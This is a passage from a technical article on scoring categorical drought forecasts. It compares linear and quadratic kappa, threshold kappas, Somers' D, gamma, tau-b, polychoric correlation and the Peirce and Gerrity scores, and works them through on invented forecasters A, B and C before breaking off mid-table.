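Linear kappa has a more direct interpretation. A's forecasts are off by an average of 0.20 classes, and shuffled forecasts would be off by an average of 1.08. The ratio is 0.185, and subtracting it from one gives A's linear kappa of 0.81. Vanbelle and colleagues recommend linear weights for agreement studies partly because an average distance in classes is easier to understand than an average squared distance.

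The same number is also an average of simpler kappas. The difference between two classes is the number of thresholds between them. If a forecaster says "moderate" and the drought is extreme, the forecast is on the wrong side of two thresholds, so its linear penalty is 2. The sum of the linear penalties therefore equals the number of errors at each threshold, added across thresholds, both for the observed penalties and for those expected by chance.

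Let $D_k$ be the share of cases on the wrong side of threshold $k$, and let $E_k$ be the share expected by chance. The kappa of the two-by-two table at that threshold is $\kappa_k = 1 - D_k/E_k$. (With only two classes there is only one size of error, so linear and quadratic weights give the same result.) Linear kappa is then

$$\kappa_l = 1 - \frac{\sum_k D_k}{\sum_k E_k} = \frac{\sum_k E_k\,\kappa_k}{\sum_k E_k}.$$

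Linearly weighted kappa is the average of the threshold kappas, weighted by the expected disagreement at each threshold. Warrens (2011), in *Cohen's linearly weighted kappa is a weighted average of 2x2 kappas*, gives a short proof and credits the underlying result to Vanbelle and Albert (2009). The breakdown for the invented forecasts follows.

| Threshold | Weight for A and B | Kappa of A | Kappa of B | Weight for C | Kappa of C |
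|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drought / moderate | 0.48 | 0.583 | 1 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Moderate / severe | 0.42 | 1 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.444 |
| Severe / extreme | 0.18 | 1 | 0.444 | 0.34 | 0.412 |
| Extreme / exceptional | none | none | none | 0.10 | 0 |
| Linear kappa | | 0.81 | 0.91 | | 0.28 |

For A, the sum is 0.48 × 0.583 + 0.42 × 1 + 0.18 × 1 = 0.88, and dividing by the total weight of 1.08 gives 0.81. C forecasts drought every time, so its kappa at the lowest threshold is zero and a user cannot learn from its forecasts whether a drought will occur.

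The threshold kappas also show why B beats A. B's kappa for extreme drought is 0.44, lower than A's at any threshold. But extreme drought is rare in the example, so random forecasts seldom disagree about it, and its threshold has only 17% of the total weight. A is weakest at the threshold for moderate drought, which has 44%. The imbalance would be greater for an unbiased forecaster in a place where the drought classes are as frequent as the official percentiles imply. The threshold for moderate drought would have about half the weight and the threshold for exceptional drought about 6%, even though exceptional drought causes the most damage.

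The two pathologists who rated the 118 slides discussed earlier agreed fairly well on average but less well at one threshold. Their linear kappa is 0.65, and Warrens calculates the kappas at the four thresholds as 0.78, 0.66, 0.46 and 0.66. The lowest is at the boundary between cancer confined to the surface layer and cancer that has begun to invade the tissue below. One pathologist classed 24% of the slides as invasive and the other 8%. A hospital could see from the threshold kappas, but not from the overall figure, which boundary its pathologists need to discuss.

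### How much the choice of measure matters in practice

How much the choice of measure matters in practice depends on how far the measures differ on actual data. De Raadt, Warrens and colleagues (2021) compared seven of them in *A Comparison of Reliability Coefficients for Ordinal Rating Scales*: the three kappas, an intraclass correlation that is unaffected by differences in means, Pearson and Spearman correlation, and Kendall's tau-b, which is based on comparing pairs of cases. They counted two measures as leading to the same conclusion if their values were within 0.10 of each other, a limit they admit is somewhat arbitrary.

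In each simulation, they drew pairs of scores for 200 cases from a joint normal distribution and cut the scores into five classes. The correlation was 0.80 or 0.40, and the two raters' means were either equal or half a unit apart, which is about half a standard deviation. They also varied the spread of the scores, which made eight set-ups, and ran each one 10,000 times. Quadratic kappa and Pearson's correlation led to the same conclusion in every run when the means were equal, and in 92% to 96% of runs when the means differed and the correlation was 0.80. Linear kappa never came within 0.10 of Pearson's correlation when the correlation was 0.80.

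They also used two sets of real ratings. In one, seven pathologists classified the 118 slides, which gives 21 pairs of raters. In the other, pairs of observers rated 31 teachers on a four-point scale. Quadratic kappa and Pearson's correlation agreed to within 0.10 for 15 of the 21 pairs of pathologists and 27 of the 31 teachers. Unweighted and quadratic kappa agreed that closely for none of the pairs of pathologists and four of the teachers. The choice between unweighted and quadratic kappa therefore mattered far more than the choice between quadratic kappa and a correlation.

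Quadratic kappa and Pearson's correlation differed most where the raters had different means, and these exceptions are more relevant to forecasting. Two of the pathologists, for example, had average classes of 2.65 and 1.76 on a scale from 1 to 5. Their correlation was 0.57, their quadratic kappa 0.40, their linear kappa 0.29 and their unweighted kappa 0.13.

Based on these results, de Raadt and colleagues recommend Pearson's correlation when the seriousness of disagreements matters, partly because few people object to it. That may be reasonable for trained raters who use the same definitions and whose average ratings seldom differ much. It would be poor advice for forecasts, because a drought model may simulate soil that is too dry everywhere yet track the changes from season to season very well. The result would resemble Forecast C, with a correlation of 1.00 and a quadratic kappa of 0.67.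 De Raadt and colleagues also show that a given bias causes a larger gap between the two measures when the correlation is stronger, so the gap is largest for the forecasters who are otherwise best.

Forecasts also differ from ratings in that they must vary less than the observations to avoid conditional bias, whereas two raters looking at the same slide have no such reason to differ in spread. With a correlation of 0.5 and no bias of either kind, the forecasts vary half as much as the observations, and their quadratic kappa is 0.40. Giving them the same spread as the observations would raise kappa to 0.50 but also increase their squared error.

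The limit of 0.10 is also loose for comparing forecasters. A and B have quadratic kappas of 0.90 and 0.95, so by this rule they would count as equally good, despite their very different records on extreme drought.

### Dependence on the marginal frequencies

The best-known complaint about kappa is that it can be low when agreement is high. Suppose a forecaster detects 80% of droughts and raises a false alarm in 10% of the cases without drought. These rates are the same everywhere, and only the frequency of drought changes.

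| Droughts per 100 cases | Forecasts correct | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 85% | 0.70 |
| 10 | 89% | 0.53 |
| 2 | 90% | 0.21 |

The share of correct forecasts rises slightly as droughts become rarer, while kappa falls by more than two thirds. Results like this began to attract attention around 1990, when medical statisticians called them a paradox.

Vanbelle and colleagues reply that kappa behaves as it should. They treat it as a measure of how well ratings distinguish between cases, which is harder when nearly all the cases are alike. The bottom row of the table supports this view. Someone who never forecast drought there would be right 98% of the time. Only about one in seven of the forecaster's warnings would come true, so a low score seems fair to the people who receive them. Vanbelle and colleagues recommend publishing every kappa with the marginal frequencies and a measure not corrected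 for chance, such as the share of exact matches or the average difference in classes.

The reply works for a single place and period but not for comparisons. If kappa is 0.70 in one county and 0.53 in another, the forecasts may be equally good at detecting drought, and the second county may just be wetter. A forecasting centre's kappa could also fall after a wet decade even if its forecasts were no worse. In *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, a paper on machine-learning classifiers, Prati and Johari (2026) state that a two-class measure is unaffected by class frequencies only if it depends solely on how often the classifier is right when the event occurs and how often it is right when the event does not occur. Kappa fails that condition because it changes between rows of the table while both rates stay the same.

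### Arbitrary weights and verbal labels

Another common objection is that the penalties are arbitrary, and that studies with different penalties are hard to compare. Some psychometricians have advised against weighted kappa altogether for this reason. Vanbelle noted in *A New Interpretation of the Weighted Kappa Coefficients* (2016) that published guidelines recommended kappa-type measures for ordered scales without saying which weights to use.

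Giving up weighted kappa does not remove the problem. Unweighted kappa also has penalties, which happen to be equal for all mistakes. Correlation has them too. Warrens showed in 2014 that Pearson's correlation is itself a weighted kappa, with the penalty

$$w_{ij} = \left(\frac{i-\bar f}{s_f} - \frac{j-\bar o}{s_o}\right)^2.$$

For Forecast C this equals $(i - j - 1)^2$, so a forecast one class too severe receives no penalty and a correct forecast receives a penalty of 1. Anyone who judges C by its correlation is using these penalties, though few people would choose them if they saw them written down.

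The penalties in weighted kappa are explicit, and a user can set them to match the actual consequences of errors. They can also differ by direction. If a water manager considers underestimating drought by one class three times as serious as overestimating it by one class, C's kappa rises from 0.28 to 0.43, because C never underestimates a drought. A and B keep their linear kappas of 0.81 and 0.91, because their errors are evenly split between the two directions. However, most studies use linear or quadratic weights because the software offers them, and changing the power of the weights or the number of classes can change the result considerably.

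Kappa values are often described with verbal labels. In 1977 J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch suggested calling values from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect", but they offered no evidence for these boundaries. C never makes a correct forecast, and without weights its agreement is worse than chance. On this scale, though, its agreement is "fair" with linear weights and "substantial" with quadratic weights.

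Vanbelle and colleagues advise against such labels. In their example, three experts classified 33 recordings of babies' heart rates during labour as normal, suspicious or pathological. The kappas are 0.48 without weights, 0.58 with linear weights and 0.70 with quadratic weights, so the label can change with the formula. The label is also uncertain because of the sample, as the 95% confidence interval for the quadratic kappa runs from 0.58 to 0.82. What counts as good enough also depends on the use. An agreement of 0.70 might satisfy someone measuring the heart rates of recreational runners, but in a delivery room it could lead to too much or too little treatment.

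Labels may help readers interpret a kappa value, and Vanbelle and colleagues accept that researchers may set their own standards if they give reasons. For drought forecasts, a more useful guide would be the kappa of a simple alternative, such as forecasting that this month's class will continue. Estimating kappa's uncertainty also requires more care than in medicine, because the usual formulas assume independent cases and drought changes slowly. A year of weekly maps for one county therefore contains much less information than 52 separate patients would.

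### A chance baseline made for two raters

Kappa's definition of chance agreement suits two raters of equal standing. Vanbelle and colleagues describe it as each rater rolling a loaded die whose sides come up as often as that rater used each class. One alternative definition gives both raters the same loaded die, and another gives them fair dice. With quadratic penalties, C scores 0.75 with fair dice, 0.67 with separate loaded dice and 0.60 with a shared loaded die. Vanbelle and colleagues prefer separate loaded dice for comparing raters, because people differ in how readily they use the severe classes.

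However, an observation differs from a second opinion because nobody chooses how often droughts occur. The forecaster does choose how often to name each class, so if the reference forecast copies those frequencies, a forecaster who names severe classes too often is compared with random forecasts that have the same fault. The choice of reference has a large effect on C. JWGFVR comments that random chance is usually not the best reference in meteorology, and that climatology may be better.

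| Reference forecast, with squared penalties | Penalty of the reference | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, with the forecaster's own frequencies (quadratic kappa) | 2 for A and B, 3 for C | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| Random, with the climatological frequencies | 2 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Always moderate drought | 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0 |

A and B are unbiased, so they get the same score with either random reference. C's score falls by a quarter when the reference no longer shares its bias, and to zero when the reference is the constant forecast.

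Weather services have calculated the "Heidke score" with several different baselines. Environment Canada's *Information on Contingency Tables* defines two versions for forecasts with three classes. One takes its chance term from both sets of marginal frequencies, which makes it Cohen's kappa, and the other uses fixed probabilities of 40%, 20% and 40%. NOAA's *Land Surface Monitoring and Prediction*, a page on soil-moisture outlooks, divides the climate record into three equal classes and assumes that chance gets a third of the cases right. The Developmental Testbed Center's *Multicategorical Skill Scores*, a guide to verification software, notes that the baseline is often climatology or an older version of a model. A published Heidke score therefore equals kappa only if its chance term comes from both sets of marginal frequencies in the table being scored.

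A fixed baseline prevents forecasters from changing the reference by changing how often they name each class, but the assumed frequencies may not fit the period. If chance agreement is set at one third and most cases in a dry decade fall in the lowest class, a forecaster who always names that class will appear skilful. Kappa gives every constant forecast a score of zero, because shuffling identical forecasts does not change their agreement with the observations.

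The objection is also weaker for drought than for rainfall or temperature, because the observed class on the Drought Monitor is partly an expert judgement. Kappa would be a natural way to compare two authors who had mapped the same week independently. Its symmetry is harder to justify when aid payments depend on the published map, because a rancher then needs a forecast of the class on that map, whoever drew it.

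## Measures that use only order, and the correlation behind the classes

Pearson's correlation and weighted kappa require numbers for the classes, and Spearman's correlation replaces those numbers with average ranks. Some other measures need neither, because they are calculated by comparing cases two at a time and counting how often the forecasts put the two in the right order.

### Concordant, discordant and tied pairs

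Suppose one county ends the season in moderate drought and another in extreme drought. The pair is concordant if the forecaster named a more severe class for the second county than for the first, and discordant if the forecaster named a less severe one. A pair is tied on the forecast if both counties had the same forecast, and tied on the observation if both ended in the same class. Only the order matters, so forecasts of "none" for the county in moderate drought and "moderate" for the county in extreme drought would make the pair concordant, even though both forecasts were wrong.

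The counts come straight from the contingency table. Minitab's *measures of concordance for ordinal categories*, a help page for statistical software, gives these formulas for the concordant pairs $n_c$ and the discordant pairs $n_d$:

$$n_c = \sum_{i<k}\sum_{j<l} n_{ij}\,n_{kl}, \qquad n_d = \sum_{i<k}\sum_{j>l} n_{ij}\,n_{kl}.$$

The number of concordant pairs is the sum, over all cells, of each cell's count times the total count in the cells both below it and to its right. The number of discordant pairs is the same sum using the cells both below and to the left.

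The 100 invented cases form 4,950 pairs, and 3,500 of these have different outcomes. In A's table, each of the 30 cases in the top left cell has 50 cases below and to the right, which makes 1,500 concordant pairs. Each case in the two groups of 10 errors has 30 such cases, which adds 600. The 20 correct forecasts of class 1 add another 600 and the 20 of class 2 add 200, for a total of 2,900. The only discordant pairs match a case from one group of errors with a case from the other, so there are 10 × 10 = 100. In the remaining 500 pairs with different outcomes, A gave both cases the same forecast.

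B has 3,375 concordant pairs, 25 discordant pairs and 100 tied on the forecast. C puts all 3,500 pairs in the right order.

### Gamma, Somers' D and tau-b

The three best-known measures all start from the surplus of concordant over discordant pairs. They differ in the number they divide it by. With $t_f$ for the pairs tied only on the forecast and $t_o$ for those tied only on the observation,

$$\gamma = \frac{n_c-n_d}{n_c+n_d}, \qquad D = \frac{n_c-n_d}{n_c+n_d+t_f}, \qquad \tau_b = \frac{n_c-n_d}{\sqrt{(n_c+n_d+t_f)(n_c+n_d+t_o)}}.$$

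Goodman and Kruskal's gamma excludes every tied pair. Somers' D, in the version given here, excludes pairs with the same outcome but includes pairs with the same forecast, so its denominator is all 3,500 pairs with different outcomes. It is the chance that the forecasts rank a random pair of these in the right order minus the chance that they rank it in the wrong order. For A that is 83% minus 3%, or 0.80.

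A second version of Somers' D swaps the roles of forecast and observation. Kendall's tau-b is the geometric mean of the two versions, with their common sign, as Newson (2002), in *Parameters behind "nonparametric" statistics*, explains. It therefore treats forecast and observation alike. (A simpler version, tau-a, divides by all 4,950 pairs, so even a perfect forecaster would score only 0.71 here.)

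The last column of the table below adds a forecaster who says only "drought" or "no drought" and is always right.

| | A | B | C | Drought or no drought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concordant pairs | 2,900 | 3,375 | 3,500 | 2,400 |
| Discordant pairs | 100 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Tied on the forecast only | 500 | 100 | 0 | 1,100 |
| Tied on the observation only | 500 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Gamma | 0.93 | 0.985 | 1 | 1 |
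| Kendall's tau-b | 0.80 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Somers' D | 0.80 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.69 |

The new forecaster gets a perfect gamma despite never distinguishing moderate from extreme drought. Gamma leaves out the 1,100 pairs in which that distinction mattered, because they are all ties. A forecaster who said "no drought" 99 times and correctly said "extreme drought" once would also get a gamma of 1, but a Somers' D of 0.03.

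Tau-b penalizes the missing detail only mildly. It puts the two-class forecaster slightly above A, while Somers' D puts A well ahead. The two-class forecaster's tau-b is higher than its Somers' D because tau-b averages in the second version of Somers' D. That version is 1 for this forecaster, because whenever two of its forecasts differ, the outcomes differ in the same direction.

Gamma has the same problem on real forecasts of rare events. With only two classes, gamma equals Yule's Q, and Somers' D equals the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. Juras and Pasarić calculated both for U.S. forecasts of more than an inch of rain in a day, which fell in about 0.2% of cases. In 2001 such rain was forecast only a third as often as it occurred, yet gamma was 0.985, while Somers' D was 0.07. They found that gamma exceeds 0.9 for almost any moderately skilled forecaster of an event this rare.

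*Measuring ordinal association in situations that contain tied scores* (Gonzalez and Nelson, 1996) recommends excluding ties, as gamma does, when the way of collecting the data forces them to occur, such as when people rate many items on a short scale. Sorting a hundred droughts into five classes must produce ties, but Somers' D doesn't penalize a perfect forecaster for them, because a perfect forecaster gives two cases the same class only when they have the same outcome. If an agency allows only the words "drought" and "no drought", a gamma of 1 shows that the forecaster did everything the format permitted. But Somers' D is more informative for a user who needs to tell one drought from another.

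### Relabelling the classes

None of these measures changes if the classes get new numbers in the same order, because the counts depend only on whether one class is higher than another. Numbering the classes 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 reversed the ranking of A and B under quadratic kappa, but it has no effect here. The classes could even have names instead of numbers, as long as their order is known. Common classes still have more influence than rare ones because they supply more of the pairs.

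Measures that use only order are also less affected by a few extreme cases. In *Seasonal and longer-range forecasts*, Mason (2012) examines 30 years of rainfall forecasts for Kalbarri in Western Australia. The Pearson correlation was 0.39, but it fell to 0.08 without the three wettest years, which accounted for more than half of the variance. Mason argues that Pearson's correlation is too strict a test where little is predictable, because it requires the observations to rise by a fixed amount for each rise in the forecast. Forecasts can be useful even if the two only tend to rise together.

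### The generalized discrimination score

Officials and members of the public often ask forecasters how often they are right. The share of exact matches is a poor answer because it can overstate skill, as it did for Finley's tornado forecasts, or understate it, as it does for U.S. seasonal forecasts, which are right only about 40% of the time but still have skill. *A Generic Forecast Verification Framework for Administrative Purposes* (Mason and Weigel, 2009) proposed a different measure, which Mason later called the generalized discrimination score.

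Take two cases with different outcomes and use the forecasts to guess which outcome was more severe. If the forecasts are the same, toss a coin. The score is the chance of guessing correctly:

$$\frac{n_c + \tfrac{1}{2}t_f}{n_c+n_d+t_f} = \frac{D+1}{2}.$$

It is therefore Somers' D rescaled so that guessing scores 50%. A scores 90%, B 98%, C 100% and the forecaster with only two classes 84%. Finley's tornado forecasts score 76%, and never forecasting a tornado scores 50%.

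The score can also express a correlation in more familiar terms. When forecast and observation are continuous and jointly normal, Kendall's tau (without ties, all the versions are the same) has a fixed relation to Pearson's correlation, which Newson calls Greiner's relation:

$$r = \sin\left(\frac{\pi}{2}\tau\right).$$

A correlation of 0.5 gives a tau of one third and so a generalized discrimination score of 67%, which means the forecasts would identify the drier of two seasons two-thirds of the time.

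The number of classes affects the score. Mason and Weigel tested 40 forecasts, one made each August, of the following January's sea temperature in the part of the Pacific used to track El Niño. The score was 93% with two classes, 90% with four, and 87% when every year had to be ranked. They regard this as a trade-off between precision and skill, because finer distinctions are harder to get right.

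In the four-class version, the model ran slightly warm. It forecast "cold" for 9 Januaries, although 15 were cold, and 7 of the cold Januaries got the same "cool" forecast as most of the cool ones. Those ties lowered the score. Bias therefore affects a measure of order when it pushes different outcomes into the same forecast class, but not when it moves every class up by one, as in Forecast C.

Mason and Weigel acknowledge that people may misread a high score as proof that the forecasts are reliable as issued. They recommend measuring reliability separately and describing the score as a measure of potential usefulness.

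### Tetrachoric and polychoric correlation

Drought severity is continuous, but the published map shows only a few classes. Another approach is to estimate the correlation between a hidden continuous forecast and a hidden continuous observation. In 1900, Karl Pearson proposed this for tables with two classes, as tetrachoric correlation. Polychoric correlation extends it to more classes. Like the earlier conversion from Heidke scores, both methods assume that the classes come from cutting two jointly normal variables at thresholds. Here, however, each variable may first be rescaled to a normal curve.

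The estimate usually takes two steps, which Welz, Mair and Alfons (2024), in *Robust Estimation of Polychoric Correlation*, set out:

1. Use the marginal frequencies to place the thresholds. In the example, 40% of the observations are in class 0, so the first threshold goes where 40% of a normal curve lies below it, at -0.25 standard deviations. The other two thresholds fall at 0.52 and 1.28.
2. The thresholds divide the joint normal distribution into rectangles, one for each cell of the table. For any hidden correlation $\rho$, the probability of landing in a rectangle is $p_{ij}(\rho)$. Choose the $\rho$ that makes the actual table most likely, by maximizing

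$$\sum_{i,j} n_{ij}\,\ln p_{ij}(\rho).$$

It is also possible to estimate the thresholds and the correlation together, but Juras and Pasarić report that this makes little practical difference.

The estimated correlation is about 0.97 for A and about 0.99 for B. For C it is 1, because all of C's cases lie along a single diagonal and only a perfect correlation could produce such a table. As with gamma and Somers' D, a uniform shift in the forecasts has no effect. Here the shift only moves the forecast thresholds, which don't affect the correlation.

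### Association, bias and event frequency as separate measurements

Juras and Pasarić see this independence as the method's main advantage. Most scores for contingency tables combine the association between forecast and observation, the bias, and how often the event occurs, so it is hard to tell which of these caused a change in the score.

They give an example from U.S. forecasts of measurable rain. From 2003 to 2004, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate fell from 0.636 to 0.616, while the Heidke score rose from 0.503 to 0.513. The tetrachoric correlation hardly changed, from 0.802 to 0.796. The two scores moved in opposite directions mainly because the bias changed, with rain forecast 61% too often in 2003 and 48% too often in 2004.

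The choice among the three measurements can also change which forecast looks better. In a comparison of two methods for forecasting fog three hours ahead, a statistical model had a higher Somers' D than assuming that present conditions would continue (0.69 against 0.54), but a lower tetrachoric correlation (0.81 against 0.90). The model forecast fog more than twice as often as it occurred, and so correctly predicted more of it. Juras and Pasarić suggest that the simpler method could do the same by also forecasting fog whenever visibility was already below about 3 kilometres, and would then probably outperform the model. This is again the argument for potential skill, and it applies only to someone who has the visibility readings.

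They applied the approach to a table of more than 11 million U.S. rainfall forecasts and observations from 2005, with six classes from almost no rain to more than an inch a day. The polychoric correlation was 0.795. From this correlation and the marginal frequencies, they rebuilt the 36 cells of the table, with differences that added up to only 1.8% of the cases. The approach summarizes a table with $K$ classes in about $2K$ numbers instead of $K^2$: the correlation, a bias and an event frequency for each threshold, and the number of cases.

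Next they tested whether exaggerating the forecasts would raise the scores. They moved every forecast in the four middle classes into the top one, which meant predicting more than an inch of rain in almost 20% of cases, over a hundred times as often as it fell. One of the equitable scores, which are supposed to give no credit for constant or random forecasts, rose from 0.423 to 0.711. The polychoric correlation rose only from 0.795 to 0.798, so a forecaster judged by it would have gained almost nothing by exaggerating, but would have lost nothing either.

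Pasarić and Juras (2009), in *Polychoric correlation coefficient in forecast verification based on KxK contingency tables*, obtained an even closer fit for U.S. rainfall in 2008, with the actual and rebuilt tables differing by 1.15%. They also analysed forecasts of temperature change in 11 classes from four sources. The polychoric correlations were within about 0.015 of the ordinary ones, but the actual and rebuilt tables differed by 17% to 21%. Much of that difference could be chance, since 590 forecasts were spread over 121 cells, and Pasarić and Juras leave open whether it reflects real features of the forecasts. Merging the 11 classes into 3 lowered the correlations by 0.01 to 0.05, although under the model the number of classes should make no systematic difference.

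*Multicategorical contingency tables in the precipitation forecast verification* (Pasaric and Juras, 2011) concludes that no single score can cover every aspect of forecast quality, and that each should therefore measure one aspect independently of the others.

### The assumptions applied to drought

Some drought indices seem well suited to this method. The Standardized Precipitation Index, for example, is designed to be normally distributed. According to the Climate Data Guide's *Standardized Precipitation Index (SPI)*, analysts fit a skewed distribution to the rainfall record and then convert it to a normal one.

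The conversion doesn't always succeed. *Revisão da definição probabilística de seca*, a study of the index and its use in agriculture, recommends testing the results for normality before choosing the shortest period the index will cover. Where about half of such periods have no rain, the index may wrongly show a drought ending or easing. The rainless periods are all tied, and no formula based on rainfall alone can separate them.

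Skewed forecasts need not be a serious problem, because a variable with a long tail can be stretched or compressed into a normal shape without changing the order of its values or their classes. Juras and Pasarić compared original values with their normal versions for two families of distributions common in meteorology. The two were almost always closely correlated, with a minimum of 0.89 for the family often used for rainfall. The hidden correlation should therefore be close to the ordinary correlation of the original quantities.

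That check treats each variable separately, but the method needs them to be jointly normal. Two variables can each be normal without being jointly normal, for instance if a forecaster tracks ordinary dry spells well but cannot tell severe droughts from extreme ones. Moss and Grønneberg (2022), in *Partial Identification of Latent Correlations with Ordinal Data*, worked out what can be inferred about the correlation from a table without assuming joint normality. If the distributions of the two hidden variables are unknown, any correlation between -1 and 1 is possible. Even when both distributions are known, as they might be for a standardized drought index, ten classes are not enough to determine the correlation precisely.

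Statisticians used to think that the method tolerated moderate departures from normality. Welz and colleagues explain that this belief came from faulty simulations. Once the supposedly non-normal data in those simulations were sorted into classes, they were indistinguishable from data generated by normal variables. In simulations without this fault, the method's estimates had large errors. A small share of uninformative cases can also distort the estimate. In a personality survey where some people had probably answered carelessly, Welz and colleagues' more robust method gave correlations that differed from the usual ones by up to 0.3.

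A simple check is to calculate the tetrachoric correlation at each threshold. If the assumption holds, the values should be about the same. A's is 0.80 at the threshold for moderate drought and 1 at the other two. B's is 0.74 at the threshold for extreme drought and 1 at the other two. A single polychoric correlation describes neither well. A's estimate of 0.97 implies about 4 misses at the lowest threshold, 4 at the next and 2 at the highest, but the actual numbers are 10, 0 and 0. If A's table is rebuilt from that estimate, the differences from the actual table add up to about 38% of the cases.

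A close overall fit can hide serious errors in rare classes. In the 2005 rainfall table, 77% of the cases were dry forecasts followed by dry weather, which makes a small total difference easier to achieve. The largest misses were roughly 1,000 cases in which more than an inch of rain fell after a forecast of almost none, and the fitted model accounts for very few of them. The equivalent for drought would be an extreme drought after a forecast of no drought.

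Exceptional drought is rare, so empty cells are a further difficulty. If a threshold has no misses or no false alarms, its tetrachoric correlation is 1. Suppose exceptional drought occurs twice in 100 cases and a forecaster forecasts it twice. The correlation at that threshold is -1 if both forecasts are wrong, 0.85 if one is right and 1 if both are. The polychoric correlation is steadier because it uses all the thresholds, but it would still be 1 for the forecaster who says only "drought" or "no drought" and is always right. Juras and Pasarić advise extreme caution with such tables and suggest replacing the zero with various values below half a case to see how much the result changes.

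The software package *smartcor* (2026) chooses the measure automatically. It uses Kendall's tau if a statistical test rejects joint normality, and polychoric correlation otherwise. With a short drought record, the test may fail to reject normality because there are too few cases. If the forecasts and observations are available as index values, it is better to correlate those directly, since they are the variables that polychoric correlation has to infer from the classes. If only the classes are published, Somers' D is safer because it doesn't depend on a model of the underlying variables.

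### Reporting bias alongside order

All the measures in this section give Forecast C a perfect score, so they need to be reported with a measure of bias. The simplest is the ratio Juras and Pasarić use, which is calculated at each threshold by dividing the number of forecasts of that class or worse by the number of times that class or worse occurred.

| Threshold | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate drought or worse | 60/60 = 1 | 60/60 = 1 | 100/60 = 1.7 |
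| Severe drought or worse | 30/30 = 1 | 30/30 = 1 | 60/30 = 2 |
| Extreme drought or worse | 10/10 = 1 | 10/10 = 1 | 30/10 = 3 |
| Exceptional drought | none forecast or observed | none forecast or observed | 10 forecast, none observed |

Moving every forecast down a class corrects all of C's errors only because C's forecasts are perfectly associated with the observed classes. For a forecaster with the same bias but a Somers' D of 0.3, the same change would correct how often each class was forecast, but many of the forecasts would still not match the observed class.

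## Equitable scores from weather-forecast verification

Forecasting "moderate drought" every time takes no skill, and neither does picking a class at random, but simple scores reward some of these strategies more than others. In the invented example, a forecaster who always said "no drought" would be right in 40% of cases, and one who always said "extreme drought" would be right in 10%. If the score is the average difference in classes between forecast and outcome, always saying "moderate drought" does best, with an average error of 0.8 classes, compared with 1.0 for "no drought" and 2.0 for "extreme drought".

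Meteorologists wanted a score that gives all such habits the same value, usually zero. Lev Gandin and Allan Murphy named this property equitability in 1992, but the idea is older. In *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour*, Taggart and Loveday (2026) find it in papers from the 1950s and 1960s and in a score from 1884.

### The Gandin-Murphy conditions

Gandin and Murphy considered scores that give a fixed reward $s_{ij}$ for forecasting class $i$ when class $j$ occurs. A forecaster's score is the average reward over all cases. The rewards form a scoring matrix, which may depend on how often each class occurs but not on the forecasts. If $q_j$ is the frequency of class $j$, the conditions are

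$$\sum_j q_j\,s_{ij} = 0 \ \text{ for every class } i, \qquad \sum_j q_j\,s_{jj} = 1.$$

The first condition gives one equation for each class, which sets the average score for always forecasting that class to zero. Random forecasts then also average zero, because they are mixtures of constant forecasts. The second condition gives perfect forecasts an average score of 1. Gandin and Murphy also required the matrix to be symmetric, so that $s_{ij} = s_{ji}$, and larger errors to score lower than smaller ones.

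A matrix for $K$ classes has $K^2$ entries. Symmetry leaves $K(K+1)/2$ of them to choose, and the equations fix another $K+1$, so no free entries remain with two classes, two remain with three, and nine remain with five. A penalty equal to the class difference does not meet the conditions because, as Kubo, Den and Ishii (2017) point out in *Verification of operational solar flare forecast*, it cannot give all constant forecasts the same score whatever the class frequencies.

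*Equitability revisited* (Hogan, Ferro and colleagues, 2010) separates two requirements in this definition. All unskilled forecasts must have the same expected score, and each cell must have a fixed reward. Kappa meets the first requirement but not the second, because its chance term depends on how often the forecaster names each class. Hogan and colleagues consider only the first requirement essential.

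They also warn that some measures thought to be equitable are so only in very large samples. The "equitable threat score", a common measure for rainfall, gives random forecasts a positive score on average, but that average is below 0.01 with more than about 30 cases. Gamma for two classes is much worse. If an event happens 2% of the time, unbiased random forecasts score about -0.5 on average in samples of 1,000 cases, and the average comes within 0.01 of zero only with more than 25,000 cases.

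### The Peirce score for two classes

With two classes, the only score that satisfies the conditions is the hit rate (the share of events that the forecaster predicted) minus the false-alarm rate (the share of non-events for which the forecaster predicted an event). C. S. Peirce proposed this score in 1884 in response to Finley's tornado forecasts.

Its scoring matrix gives constant forecasts a total score of zero. If the event has frequency $e$, a hit scores $(1-e)/e$, a correct "no" scores $e/(1-e)$, and a miss or false alarm loses 1. Tornadoes occurred on 51 of Finley's 2,803 occasions, so each hit scores about 54 points and each correct "no tornado" about 0.02. A forecaster who never predicted a tornado would lose 51 points on the tornadoes and gain 51 on the other 2,752 occasions. Finley gained 1,511 points from his 28 hits and about 50 from his correct "no tornado" forecasts, and lost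 95 for his 95 errors, so his average score per forecast was 0.52.

The Peirce score allows a fairer comparison between counties than kappa because it doesn't fall when the same hit and false-alarm rates apply to a rarer event. However, JWGFVR cautions that the score depends mostly on the hit rate when events are rare. Finley's false-alarm rate was under 3% because there were so many occasions without a tornado, but 72 of his 100 tornado forecasts were wrong.

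### The Gerrity score as an average over thresholds

For three or more classes, Gandin and Murphy left some of the numbers to the user. Later in 1992 Joseph Gerrity published a formula that fixes them all. Let $e_k$ be the frequency with which the observed class is above threshold $k$. Score the forecast at that threshold with Peirce's rewards:

$$t_k(i,j) = \begin{cases} (1-e_k)/e_k & \text{if forecast and observation are both above the threshold,}\\ e_k/(1-e_k) & \text{if both are below it,}\\ -1 & \text{if they are on opposite sides.}\end{cases}$$

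Gerrity's reward is the plain average over the $K-1$ thresholds:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} t_k(i,j).$$

The Gerrity score is the average of these rewards over all cases. It equals the plain average of the Peirce scores at the $K-1$ thresholds, as long as the frequencies $e_k$ come from the cases being scored.

At the threshold for moderate drought, A predicted 50 of the 60 droughts and gave false alarms in 10 of the 40 other cases, so its Peirce score is 0.833 - 0.250 = 0.583. B predicted 5 of the 10 extreme droughts and gave false alarms in 5 of the 90 other cases, so its score at the threshold for extreme drought is 0.500 - 0.056 = 0.444.

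| Threshold | Peirce score of A | Peirce score of B | Share of the weight in linear kappa | Share of the weight in the Gerrity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drought / moderate | 0.583 | 1 | 44% | 33% |
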